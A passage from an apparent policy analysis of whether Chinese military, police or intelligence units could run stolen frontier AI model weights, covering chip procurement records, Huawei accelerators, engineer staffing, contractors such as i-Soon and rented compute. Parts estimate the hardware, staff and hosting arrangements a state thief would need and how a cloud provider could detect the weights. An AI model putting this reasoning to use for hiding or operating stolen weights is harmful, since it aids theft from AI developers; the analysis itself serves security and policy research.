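These are limits of memory, and speed would be a problem too. If a machine's memory is full and it reads everything at each step, the most tokens per second that each user can get is

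memory bandwidth ÷ memory capacity

The ceiling is about 42 tokens a second for both the H100 and the H20, and about 25 for the larger A100. Lambda's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro reached about a third of its ceiling. At that fraction, the H100 and H20 would produce about 14 tokens a second and the A100 about 8, which is fast enough for a person to read along or for an agent to work overnight.

Any one of the last three orders, if the supplier delivered it, would therefore be enough for a trial with 32 simultaneous requests. None would be nearly enough to serve a unit running a thousand agents. Even at the H200's rate of 1.4 agents per accelerator, 16 chips would serve 22 agents and 32 would serve 45, and these older chips would serve fewer. A model three times larger, which may be closer to the size of Anthropic's Mythos, would fit only on the A100 servers, and only at 4-bit precision.

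The buyers intended these machines for password cracking, which may make them less suited to running a stolen model. Hashcat guesses a password, scrambles it the way the target system does and compares the result with the stored scrambled password. Each guess is independent, so the chips don't need to exchange data as they would when sharing a large model. A unit that bought servers for hashcat had no reason to pay for fast links between the chips, and without them the speeds above would be lower still.

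The sixteen H100s could have held DeepSeek's full R1, but the laboratory apparently thought the 70-billion-parameter version, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, was good enough. At 16 bits, the two models that the laboratory named would take up 140 GB and 64 GB, so three H100s would hold both. But the laboratory may well have planned to fine-tune both models on its own sensor data. Retraining every weight of the larger one would take about 840 GB, which sixteen H100s can hold with room for intermediate results.

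Prices suggest that a typical order is for a single server. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 Chinese firms that Nvidia lists as partners had won contracts since 2022 from buyers with military ties, including a PLA unit. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found at least 56 restricted chips worth 11.9 million yuan in university and institute purchases, or about 213,000 yuan each. At that price, 1.7 million yuan buys eight chips. Many of the contracts The Wire China reviewed may not have included Nvidia products, so eight is an upper estimate for the average order. According to Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*, a Bloomberg review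 of Chinese universities found that many records were for one server with eight chips or for rented computing.

The large exception in WireScreen's data is a 474-node cluster for the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs with the military universities.

### Chinese models on closed networks

The procurement records in the House committees' report of November 2026 include several requests for particular models, which show what a unit intends to run and not just what its chips could run. The October 2024 request, IANS reports, was for Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, where staff could adapt them to local needs. The request was modest, since the GLM-4 model that Zhipu had published a few months before has about 9 billion parameters and fits on a single accelerator.

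In January 2026 the military asked for servers for an "intelligent command information system" on which developers could work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. In July a buyer wanted to run DeepSeek or Qwen locally to write and check patients' records and help doctors with decisions. Another notice that month specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where it had to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick found the same two phrases in a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui that wanted a cyber range compatible with DeepSeek. Either the PLA now has standard wording for such ranges, or the Anhui unit was trying again to buy one. The House committees identified no live operation in which the military used DeepSeek.

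The most demanding request dates from May 2026, when a military buyer asked for comments on a project to run models from four families (DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax) entirely on an internal network without internet access. The models were to write software and power agents. DeepSeek and Qwen come in small and large versions, but Moonshot's main models have about a trillion parameters. If the buyer meant the full Kimi, it was planning to run a model as large as the one a thief would have to run. Keeping both Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro loaded at 8 bits would take 2.6 TB of memory, which requires three nodes of H200s.

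This is the closest thing in the public record to a practice run for using stolen weights. It is only a request for comments, so the buyer may have dropped the idea or settled for smaller models.

The requests also show wide demand for small jobs. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of notices in six months for tools built on DeepSeek. The PLA's platform publishes about 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share of its purchasing. McFaul and Bresnick quote an August 2025 notice for a single system that combines translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Such work could run on one server.

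Some people who write about these models in the PLA seem to misunderstand how much computing power they need. Cheung and Lau report that experts at an army academy consider R1 too large for small vehicles and drones and recommend the "more compact" V3. The two models are the same size, since R1 is V3 with further training. Perhaps the experts meant one of the small distilled versions, or the summary misstates their point.

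### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia disputes the significance of these records. John Rizzo, a company spokesman, told the Times that advanced AI systems generally run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, far more than WireScreen's records show. He said China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare", and that it would make no more sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology than for the American military to use Chinese products. Nvidia told The Wire China that the matter amounted to "a few dozen second-hand GPUs".

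The figure of "a few dozen" is probably too low. The Beijing order and the sixteen H100s alone come to 48 chips, if the servers held eight each, and they are two cases among hundreds of records. The comparison with 100,000 chips is accurate but concerns training frontier models. A thief who already has the weights doesn't need to train the model and needs between 8 and 24 accelerators to load it, so an amount of hardware that Nvidia calls trivial is enough for a trial.

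Rizzo also told Reuters in October 2025 that nobody could use restricted products for military purposes without support, software or maintenance. That overstates the difficulty, because Nvidia's basic software and the main serving engines are free to download, and Thubron mentions a growing trade in China in repairing Nvidia's advanced chips. But the PLA's servers are ageing and their owners can't ask the maker for help, which would matter more for a service that has to run all day than for a trial.

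Costello told the Times that the data proved "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. That claim goes beyond his evidence, because the records show that some suppliers agreed to deliver but do not document any deliveries.

McFaul and Bresnick argue that the PLA gains from American chips both by buying them and by adopting Chinese models that companies trained on them. They concede that they can't assess the scale of the PLA's use from their documents, but still conclude that wider access would probably strengthen its AI.

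All of these sources have an interest in the outcome. Nvidia wants permission to sell in China, WireScreen sells the kind of data its report relies on, and CSET's researchers published their article just before a House committee took up a package of bills to restrict chip exports. The Wire China's articles do not independently confirm WireScreen's report, because the magazine and WireScreen share a founder and the magazine worked from WireScreen's records.

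Costello's and Nvidia's accounts both imply that a military unit could find the hardware for a trial of stolen weights. If Costello is right, some cyber units have Nvidia servers that could hold a trillion-parameter model. If Nvidia is right, the PLA can have as many Huawei chips as it likes, and its remaining problem is the software work of adapting an American model to run on them. The accounts differ on whether a unit could find enough hardware to run a thousand agents, and the answer depends mostly on Huawei.

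### Huawei chips in military hands

CSET examined 24 public contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020 and identified 97 AI chips. American companies designed nearly all of them, and CSET found no orders for high-end AI chips from Huawei or any other Chinese company.

By 2025 this had changed. Cheung and Lau describe Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that may work on classified projects. Its servers mainly use Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend accelerators, and it advertises that their core components are Chinese. It has won contracts worth tens of millions of yuan to supply AI hardware to the PLA and other defence bodies, such as the state company that builds China's space rockets. At 2 million yuan a server, 30 million yuan would buy fifteen servers, about twice as many as in all the Nvidia orders in the table above. Cheung and Lau don't say how the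 machines were divided among the buyers.

Cheung also told Reuters that the military was turning more often to contractors who claim to use only domestic hardware. Reuters found that PLA affiliates were seeking and using Huawei chips, but couldn't confirm the trend. In two years of patent applications from the National University of Defense Technology and seven other defence-linked universities, Reuters found 35 that mention the A100 and 15 that mention Ascend chips. Patent applications are filed months or years after the experiments they describe, so these numbers probably reflect the machines of 2022 to 2024 better than those of today.

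According to the Times, regulations also encourage the military to buy Chinese technology, and McFaul and Bresnick found a requirement to do so in many of the notices. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* reports that Beijing has ordered customs officers to intercept H200s at the border to help domestic chip makers.

A notice for a "domestic" server is poor evidence that the accelerator inside is domestic, though. WireScreen found that units often wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from Sugon or Inspur, PLA-approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase looked Chinese on paper. The 100 Trust contracts are better evidence because the company says which chips it uses.

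The Ascend 910B, the common model of 2024 and 2025, has 64 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 512 GB. The smallest copy of Mistral Large 4, the 4-bit version, takes up 525 GB, so a unit would need two such servers to load it, plus the network and software to split it between them. The newer Ascend 950, on which DeepSeek now serves customers, would do much better, but WireScreen's records stop in 2025 and none of the published cases mentions it.

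The supply of these chips is also in dispute. The Times cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei will make millions of chips in 2026. But the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission says in its annual report that Huawei and Cambricon still lag behind Nvidia and that China hasn't overcome its constraints in making logic and memory chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which cites CNBC. A shortage would hurt companies that want hundreds of thousands of accelerators, but an army that needs a few hundred for a secret project could take priority.

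### What the notices leave out

The number of records overstates what the PLA received, because some suppliers never delivered and a tender that failed and was reissued may be counted twice. If each of the 322 mentions in WireScreen's table represented one server of eight chips, the PLA would have asked for about 2,600 chips, but nobody has published the real number. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank cited by The Wire China, estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024. Even on a generous reading of the records, the PLA would have only a small share of the restricted chips in the country.

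Other gaps in the records are reasons to raise the estimate. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They note that these exclude classified purchases and that the PLA published them partly to reach commercial firms that had never worked for it. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. A project to run stolen American weights would be among the PLA's most closely guarded, so its machines are unlikely to appear in a public tender.

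Chips can also be hard to find in the records when they are bought as part of larger orders. C4ADS found this repeatedly in university purchases. A military example is the Nanjing workstations, which came with a building contract and would not have turned up in a search for the word "server". Outsiders also can't always recheck the evidence. The requests that Probasco and colleagues used are no longer online, so they cite no individual documents and ask readers to write to them instead.

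Reuters also couldn't determine whether the Nvidia hardware in its documents had entered China before the export ban. The date matters more for whether the exports were legal than for whether the chips could run a model, since a working A100 from 2021 can hold as much of a model as one smuggled in last year.

Even an exact total would be misleading, because the chips belong to dozens of units in different cities, on networks that the military keeps separate. Each unit could load a copy of a stolen model for its own staff if it had enough memory, and together the units could support many trials. But scattered machines are no use for a large training run, and each extra copy of the weights would give more people a chance to leak them. If the leadership wanted one service for all the units, it would have to gather the servers in one place, and the units that lost them would have to stop the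 work they used them for.

The records probably understate the computing power of the bodies most likely to hold stolen weights, because those bodies hide the most. The records are more reliable for ordinary units, which seem to own one or a few servers each.

### The police and the Ministry of State Security

The police publish more about their use of AI than the spy services do. Cheung and Lau found public-security researchers who want to use DeepSeek to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in surveillance video, and police forces that are testing it for merging case files, writing incident reports and advising officers on patrol. Most of these projects are pilots. Cheung and Lau add that local police still rely heavily on manpower and use DeepSeek mostly for drafting documents. Their source for this is a 2024 book that came out before DeepSeek became popular in China, so it can support only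 the point about manpower.

Police computing is also poorly suited to running a frontier model. Surveillance uses many small vision models, each running on modest hardware near the cameras, and local bureaus across the country do this work. A provincial police data centre might have enough accelerators in total to load a stolen model, but no public document shows one that does.

The records contain almost nothing about the MSS. It is not among the buyers that WireScreen names, and CSET's collection covers only the PLA. The Wire China's review of Nvidia's partners includes buyers whose names are withheld in the official data, which usually means a sensitive state body. Some of these buyers could be state security departments, but it is also possible that none are.

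The ministry's absence from the records is weak evidence about what machines it has, because it has never had to advertise for them and the sums involved are small. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* reports that a defence university paid 874,700 yuan ($123,000) for two H200s in October 2026. At that price, the 24 accelerators needed to hold one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost about 10.5 million yuan ($1.5 million), before the servers and network. A national intelligence service could pay that out of an ordinary budget and buy through a front company. Running a thousand agents would take ninety H200 nodes, with chips alone costing about $44 million, and a purchase and data centre of that size would be much harder to hide.

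## Machine-learning engineers in the armed forces and security services

A cyber unit or the MSS could probably find enough machines to test stolen weights. Whether it has enough skilled people depends on what it wants to do with the model. Improving a model takes different skills from keeping it running on a server, and many more people.

### How many people each job takes

Running a model as a service is mostly systems administration: loading the model, watching for faults, restarting what crashes and keeping requests from piling up. One good engineer can be enough for a published model. In a single-author study, Yu got DeepSeek's V4 Flash working on sixteen Ascend chips.

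A trial could manage with two or three engineers, but a service that never stops needs more. A week has 168 hours and an engineer works about 40 of them, so keeping one on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people, or five allowing for leave and illness. A unit whose agents work through the night might want five to ten. The engineers would need to know networks and one serving engine well, but not how to train a model.

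Porting a new design to new chips is harder. Shan and colleagues estimated that tuning DeepSeek's V4 took thousands of engineering hours in six weeks. At 50 hours a week each, ten people would work 3,000 hours in that time and thirty would work 9,000. Those engineers had the published design. A thief could accept slower code and leave part of the kernel work to coding agents, but if it took only the weights, it would need someone who could work out a model's design from the names and sizes of its tables, which few engineers have ever had to do.

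Training an add-on takes an engineer or two, plus people who know the subject well enough to write or check the examples. Improving a model's general abilities takes larger teams, from the seven people at Gnani.AI to the 54 behind Composer 2.

DeepSeek is a good guide to how many people work on a complete frontier-class model. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution counted 356 researchers on the company's seven main papers, the last of them on V4. A year earlier they had counted 223 on the first five. Only 31 people appear on all seven. The 356 may include people who left between papers or contributed little, while the 31 exclude recent arrivals who may matter a great deal. But 31 is a reasonable estimate of how many people carried the company's experience from one model to the next.

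### Where such people come from

China trains many of these engineers itself. Of the 271 DeepSeek researchers whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145 have worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. An intelligence service may distrust anyone who has spent years abroad, but only ten of the 31 core researchers have exclusively Chinese backgrounds. A service that rejected everyone with a foreign past could therefore lose up to two thirds of a core team like DeepSeek's. It would also lose the most cited people in the pool, the 80 who have had an American affiliation.

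Many of them also have ties to state institutions. A 2025 policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found that 53 of 211 DeepSeek authors had affiliations with the Chinese Academy of Sciences or its network. The academy is a civilian state body, so the government already pays for much of the training that DeepSeek benefits from, but it has difficulty getting such people to work for the armed forces.

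### What military writers complain about

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals and newspapers, published between January 2024 and July 2025. Contributors to these publications worry about scarce data and about officers who don't understand AI. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, for example, argues that users must learn to ask suitable questions and know a model's limits. Others propose a standard curriculum, a library of teaching cases and better incentives for talented people.

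Most of these complaints concern commanders who act on a machine's advice. Engineers testing a stolen model in a closed room don't need a brigade commander who understands AI, so the articles are weaker evidence of an engineering shortage than they may seem. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* is more relevant because it lists a lack of talent among the significant obstacles to developing AI for command and control. But building systems that work across a whole force and in battle is much harder than serving a chatbot to a few hundred people.

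An older CSET study covers articles in defence journals, most of them published before October 2022. Military writers complained of unreliable AI and poor military data, and a paper from the Dalian Naval Academy noted that some of the data was still on paper. Several writers were already suggesting that commercial firms could help process the data. A group at Tsinghua University called military AI in China "still in its infancy", which CSET thought was perhaps an overstatement. Most of the articles predate ChatGPT and provide little information about today's staff.

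Many of these writers work at military colleges and stand to gain from more money for training. Wang and colleagues also warn that journal articles may not match what units do, but they still expect the PLA to make up for its staff's lack of AI skills through outside training or outsourcing.

Procurement records also suggest that much of the relevant skill is outside the armed forces. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by the Dutch data company Datenna, reports that Xi'an Jiaotong University, a civilian university, won 82 of 114 bids for "intelligent combat" systems. But an army can buy a system that it could have built itself, so the figure doesn't prove that the PLA's own staff couldn't do the work.

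### Recruitment and pay

The PLA has recruited specialists before. In January 2018 its Academy of Military Sciences took on 120 researchers in fields including AI and quantum technology, more than 95 percent of them with academic degrees, according to Chinese reports relayed by Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *СМИ* (2018). Even if only a quarter of them worked on AI, that would be about the size of DeepSeek's core team. But they were hired years before large language models became useful, and the reports don't cover what became of them.

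Ordinary recruits are also better educated than they used to be. UA.News' *Chinese army introduces digital recruitment screening*, citing a South China Morning Post article, reports that college graduates have made up more than 70 percent of recruits for the past three years. This year the conscription authorities tested an algorithm nationwide that proposes whom to select and where to assign them. Officials in Shenzhen use city records of residents' education and specialities to find candidates. The PLA could therefore find computer science graduates among its recruits. But conscripts normally serve two years, so it would lose many of them just as they became useful, unless they signed on for longer.

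In August, disciplinary bodies disclosed that officials had helped some recruits get the postings they wanted. A secret project would need more careful selection.

The PLA also hires civilians for technical posts, and it competes with companies to recruit them. At an AI job fair in Ningbo in April 2026, 168 employers offered more than 2,500 jobs, including posts for "large model deployment engineers", which is almost exactly the job a thief would need to fill. The average salary was 160,000 yuan ($22,000), and some employers offered more than a million yuan, according to People's Daily Online's *China's AI talent race intensifies as local governments, firms ramp up recruitment* (2026). The average probably understates the pay of AI engineers, because fewer than half of the jobs were directly related to AI.

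The largest companies are also hiring widely. Global Times' *Chinese tech giants widen AI talent hunt* (2026) reports that AI-related jobs make up more than 80 percent of graduate openings at Alibaba and more than 90 percent at Baidu. The retailer JD.com is hiring more people to work on AI infrastructure and the scheduling of computing resources. People with these skills keep a service running, so companies now compete for them as well as for famous researchers.

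Government pay in China largely follows grade and seniority, so it can hardly match a million-yuan salary for a young engineer. The state could easily afford such salaries, since ten engineers would cost 10 million yuan a year, about the price of the 24 accelerators needed to hold one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3. If the leadership cared enough, it could make an exception to the pay scale or offer benefits that companies can't, such as housing or an official career.

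Time is the bigger obstacle, because a service that began recruiting after the theft would spend much of the stolen model's useful life finding candidates and checking their backgrounds. In practice, it would have to rely on engineers it already employs or can borrow quickly.

### The security services and i-Soon

In February 2024 an unknown person posted internal files from Anxun, a Chinese hacking company better known as i-Soon, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The leak contained more than 570 files, images and chat messages, including lists of employees and contract books, according to BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence agency. The security company SentinelOne treated the files' authenticity as undecided in its early analysis, *Unmasking I-Soon*. An American indictment later described much the same business. The Justice Department (2025) charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers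 of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, with hacking between about 2016 and 2023. The charges are allegations, and the defendants were at large when the department announced the charges.

i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the police, and at times it had more than 100 employees, the Justice Department says in another account of the case. It charged the bureaus between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. According to the Justice Department's indictment, it charged extra for analysing the contents, and it taught police staff to hack without its help.

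The extra charge for analysis suggests that at least some of i-Soon's customers lacked the staff, tools or time to do it themselves in those years. Language models are good at reading and sorting stolen mailboxes, so any bureau that could run one would have had less reason to pay a contractor for the work. The training for police staff also suggests that some bureaus had trouble with ordinary hacking, which is much more widely taught than running a trillion-parameter model.

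This evidence has limits. The Justice Department says that the ministries used contractors partly to hide the government's involvement, so a bureau may have hired i-Soon for work it could do itself. The 43 bureaus were also spread over at least 31 provinces and municipalities, and a provincial police bureau's use of contractors is weak evidence about the MSS's headquarters, which would be more likely to control a stolen frontier model. The alleged conduct also ended before good open-weight models and coding agents made many of these tasks easier.

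Contractors like i-Soon are also an unlikely source of machine-learning engineers. SentinelOne found that i-Soon competed for low-value contracts and that its staff complained about their pay and hoped for jobs at firms such as Qi An Xin, a large Chinese security company. i-Soon earned $55,000, or about 400,000 yuan, for data from Vietnam's economy ministry, which is less than half the annual pay of the best-paid people at the Ningbo fair. The MSS can get plenty of hackers this way, and some could learn to operate a serving engine, but engineers who have trained large models have better offers elsewhere.

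Someone leaked i-Soon's contract books, so the company would also be a risky place to keep stolen weights. Some of the hackers charged alongside its staff allegedly sold what they stole to various customers, only some of whom had ties to the state.

### Evidence of skill

Military researchers publish competent work on language models. The best-known example is ChatBIT, a military assistant built on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the original paper on ChatBIT, has six authors, according to its abstract. Three worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University of China and only two at the Academy of Military Sciences. The Beijing Institute of Technology has close ties to the defence industry, but it is a civilian university.

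ChatBIT's developers tested it against Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama, and reported that it did better on every measure. The measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. A model trained on military dialogues can score higher just by picking up the right phrasing. The test shows that the fine-tuning worked, but it is weak evidence that officers could rely on the answers.

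The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the Central Military Commission, has its own small machine-learning group at its engineering university in Xi'an. *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) surveys the design, fine-tuning and prompting of large models. *Aiwu Large Model+* (Cui, Gao and colleagues) describes a command system that the group built and tested. The two papers share four authors. The Aiwu paper's keywords include prompt engineering, which means writing good instructions for a model, and a specialised collection of military text. The group also compared models to decide which to use. This work builds on existing models, and a group that can do it could probably run an open-weight model for its own institution.

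*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, found that the PLA had designed generative AI systems for intelligence work and probably bought some. Haver judges it very likely that the PLA and the defence industry built such tools on both open and proprietary models, including foreign ones.

China's National University of Defense Technology has announced a "digital chief of staff" built partly on language models. According to Ean Libya's *«الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتقدم الصفوف.. تحول جذري بالجيش الصيني*, the system's developers say that in a simulated amphibious landing it made decisions 43 percent faster than officers with up to 12 years' experience, and that battalions are already using it. Only five officers took part in the simulation. Even so, connecting a language model to live maps and command software takes engineers who know how to keep a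 model running.

Most of this work, like the distillation papers, involves small models and narrow tasks, though the most secret units publish the least. Mistral Large 4 has about 80 times as many parameters as ChatBIT's base model.

### Running a model and improving one

The Cyberspace Force's research institutes, the larger military universities and probably the MSS's headquarters should each be able to find the handful of engineers needed to run a published model of any size, if they have the machines. Many ordinary units may have only one or two suitable people, and any model they ran would go out of service when they were posted elsewhere.

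It is uncertain whether the armed forces or security services could port a stolen model of unknown design. The ten to thirty engineers would have to include some with rare skills, and there is no sign of those skills among I-Soon's customers or in the Aiwu papers. If the thieves also took the developer's code, the job would be much closer to running a published model, and a military institute might manage it with its existing staff.

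The armed forces and security services probably could not improve a frontier model's general abilities without outside help, mainly because engineers learn this work by doing it on large clusters, including from failed runs like the one at Gnani.AI. An engineer in a unit with one or two servers does not get that practice, whatever his degree. Military universities with large computers may be exceptions. Armed forces also regularly move staff between posts, whereas companies such as DeepSeek have trained a series of large models with the same core staff.

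Thirty-one people is a tiny number for a country of 1.4 billion, and the PLA could hire a team like DeepSeek's over several years if it paid company salaries. To do so within the useful life of a stolen model, it would have to take people who already work together at a company.

### Ordering engineers to help

The Chinese government has already tightened its control over these people. In May 2026, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, described new rules requiring some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before travelling abroad. Officials choose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. By September the government had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to *China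 broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. Both articles rely on unnamed sources, who could not say how many employees the rules cover.

Separate rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities bar citizens from leaving the country if they endanger China's "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the rules' scope will become clear only when the government applies them (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

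Travel limits keep engineers in the country but don't make them work for a spy service. To decide whose travel to approve, officials must first list the country's most important AI specialists, and an intelligence service looking for people to borrow could start with that list. Bloomberg notes that the limits could also backfire by pushing ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers.

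China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens and organisations to support and assist state intelligence work. This broad duty could plausibly cover a few weeks' advice on porting a model, but it doesn't conscript anyone. Most experienced engineers are too old for ordinary peacetime conscription, though the conscription rules in force since 2023 have a separate section on wartime.

The government would more likely ask a company to lend engineers than approach the engineers directly. Company managers depend on the state for licences, subsidies and computing power, and they could lend staff without a formal order. Huawei already sends engineers to work at its customers' sites and could do the same at a military institute. Military writers have also proposed sending military staff to work on civilian projects. Wang and colleagues cite a suggestion that PLA staff should spend time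 on major civilian projects to gain experience with AI and then return to their units. That would help a unit run its own models in later years, but it is too slow to help with a theft that has already happened.

Secondment suits small, short jobs much better than large ones. Ten engineers lent for six weeks to port a model would provide about 15 person-months of work. Their employer could explain their absence as a customer project, and the weights could stay on the service's machines. The engineers would still learn how the model was built, and probably whose it was. Composer 2 had 54 contributors and took up to three months, or at most about 160 person-months. Borrowing that many people would disrupt the company that lent them, and outsiders might notice. Johnston and Zegart track DeepSeek's researchers through the author lists of its papers, and would probably see if a third of the 31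 regular authors were missing from the next one.

Engineers who work under pressure may also do worse work. A service without its own experts would struggle to tell whether a mistake, such as missing a silent bug like the one Yu found, was honest or deliberate. It would need at least a few people who understood the model well enough to check the borrowed engineers' work.

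## Renting computing power and hiring contractors without giving up the weights

A service that borrows engineers keeps the weights on its own machines, while other kinds of help put them on someone else's. The table compares four arrangements that fall between running everything in-house and permanently giving the model to a company.

| Arrangement | Chips | Staff | Custody of the weights | Who learns what the model is |
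|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented accelerator time | The provider's | The provider runs the machines, the agency runs the model | The provider, while the files are on its machines | The provider's administrators, if they look |
| Contractor's servers on a secret network | The agency's, bought from the contractor | The contractor installs and repairs, the agency operates | The agency | Nobody outside, unless the contractor adapts the software |
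| Company engineers on the premises | The agency's | Both | The agency | The engineers |
| Sealed government region of a commercial cloud | The company's | The company's security-cleared staff | The company | The cleared staff |

The staff column covers both running the model, described in the section on engineers, and running the machines. Whoever replaces the machines' parts and updates their system software can usually read any file on them. An agency can buy help with either job, but it normally loses custody of the weights only if someone else controls the machines.

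### Renting accelerator time

Under compute-as-a-service, a customer buys hours on accelerators that stay in the provider's data centre. On a supercomputer, the customer logs in over a network, copies its programs and data to shared storage, and submits a job, a short script specifying how many machines it needs and for how long. A scheduler puts the job in a queue, starts it when enough machines are free and saves the results for the customer to download. Cloud companies also rent whole servers, which the customer controls for a month or a year.

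The best-documented case of the Chinese military renting computing power involves the Joint Logistics Support Force, the PLA's arm for supplies, transport and military hospitals. WireScreen reports that the force awarded Paratera, a listed company, a 20-million-yuan ($2.8 million) framework for GPU machine-hours. A framework usually fixes the terms and a ceiling, and the customer orders as needed. At the $2 per accelerator-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, the full sum would buy 1.4 million hours, or 160 accelerators running continuously for a year. That is plenty for a trial of a trillion-parameter model. If H200s rented at the same price, the full sum would also run a thousand agents for about twelve weeks.

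WireScreen's summary doesn't include the price per hour or what the force ran, but the force's duties suggest logistics or medical work more than hacking. The contract matters to WireScreen because the chips never cross a border under a military buyer's name, so customs officers have nothing to intercept. Costello lists the growing use of such providers among his main findings.

Paratera resells computing capacity from major supercomputing centres across China, according to its hardware supplier, Lenovo. A customer that uploaded stolen weights might therefore be trusting both Paratera and the centre that owns the machines.

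Such centres are also targets. Khomenko, writing for the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that hackers claim to have taken up to 10 petabytes of data, including material on weapons tests and military simulations, allegedly from the state-run National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. The claim is unconfirmed, and nothing ties the Tianjin centre to the logistics contract. Ten petabytes would be almost 5,000 times the size of a 16-bit copy of Mistral Large 4.

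In another request, from July 2024, a PLA unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required that the supplier could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips, McFaul and Bresnick report. This was probably a smaller request than it sounds. A core is one of the many processing units in an ordinary server chip, so core hours mainly measure conventional computing. The US Army supercomputer Fran, announced in the Army Research Laboratory's *ARL DSRC Newsletter Summer 24* (2024), has 173,184 cores and could supply 10 million core hours in about 58 hours.

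Even if the unit had spent every hour on servers with 128 cores and eight A100s, it could have run only about nine of them for a year. Nine servers could hold a trillion-parameter model but would serve fewer than a hundred agents. The V100, which dates from 2017, has at most 32 GB of memory, so the smallest copy of Large 4 would need three servers with eight V100s each. A unit that would accept V100s was probably not planning to run a large language model.

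Civilian institutions have tried to rent much more computing power. In March 2024, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China asked to rent 500 cloud servers with eight A100 chips each, 4,000 in all, according to Reuters' *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*. A document from April showed that a computing-centre company in Hefei had fulfilled the tender. Reuters could not identify the cloud provider, and the tender did not include a purpose. The order is slightly larger than the 474-node cluster for the National University of Defense Technology, the biggest purchase in WireScreen's data.

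The speed of that deal is the strongest argument for renting. The institute found a supplier for 4,000 restricted chips in about a month, while Costello estimates that the PLA needed about a year to adjust its buying to export controls.

Some buyers that appear to rent computing power may have the machines in their own buildings, where they would keep custody of anything they loaded. The research firm Exovera found Chinese suppliers providing restricted hardware, or access to it, through contracts structured as services.

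### What a landlord can see

An agency that wants to run a stolen model on rented machines has to upload it. The 8-bit copy of Large 4 would take a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Encryption protects the files during the upload and in storage, but the accelerators can only calculate with decrypted numbers, so the weights must be readable in memory while the model runs. An administrator who controls the server can usually copy them from there.

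Nvidia's H100 and later chips narrow this gap with a mode that encrypts data moving between the processor and the accelerator and keeps the server's administrators out of the accelerator's memory. The older A100 and V100 don't have it. A customer also has to check that the mode is on, and the check relies on certificates from Nvidia, so a Chinese intelligence service would be trusting an American company to help hide weights stolen from another American company.

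Even an honest provider that never opens a file sees a military customer store a terabyte or more and then fill a whole server's memory for weeks. If its staff look at the names and sizes of the weight tables, they can see that the design matches no published model.

The model's answers are sensitive too. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of Broadcom warns that a model can reveal a secret by combining harmless records. His hypothetical system uses maintenance, supply and deployment data to predict which military units will soon have trouble. A provider that could read the logs of a hacking unit's agents would learn which networks the unit was attacking and how far it had got.

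A unit can avoid most of these risks by renting only for work that doesn't need the weights. For distillation, it can run the stolen teacher model on its own machines and rent accelerators only to train the student. The provider would see an ordinary small model and many documents. The simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning run mostly on ordinary processors, which a unit could rent by the core hour, although the provider would see every command the model sent. Before a theft, the unit could use rented machines to rehearse with open-weight models and tune its serving software.

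Supercomputers also suit overnight tests and training runs better than services that agents call at all hours. Their schedulers often stop jobs after a few days, and a job may wait in the queue before it starts. A service that must always be available needs servers that one customer holds permanently, and an agency that needs such servers might as well buy them, if it can.

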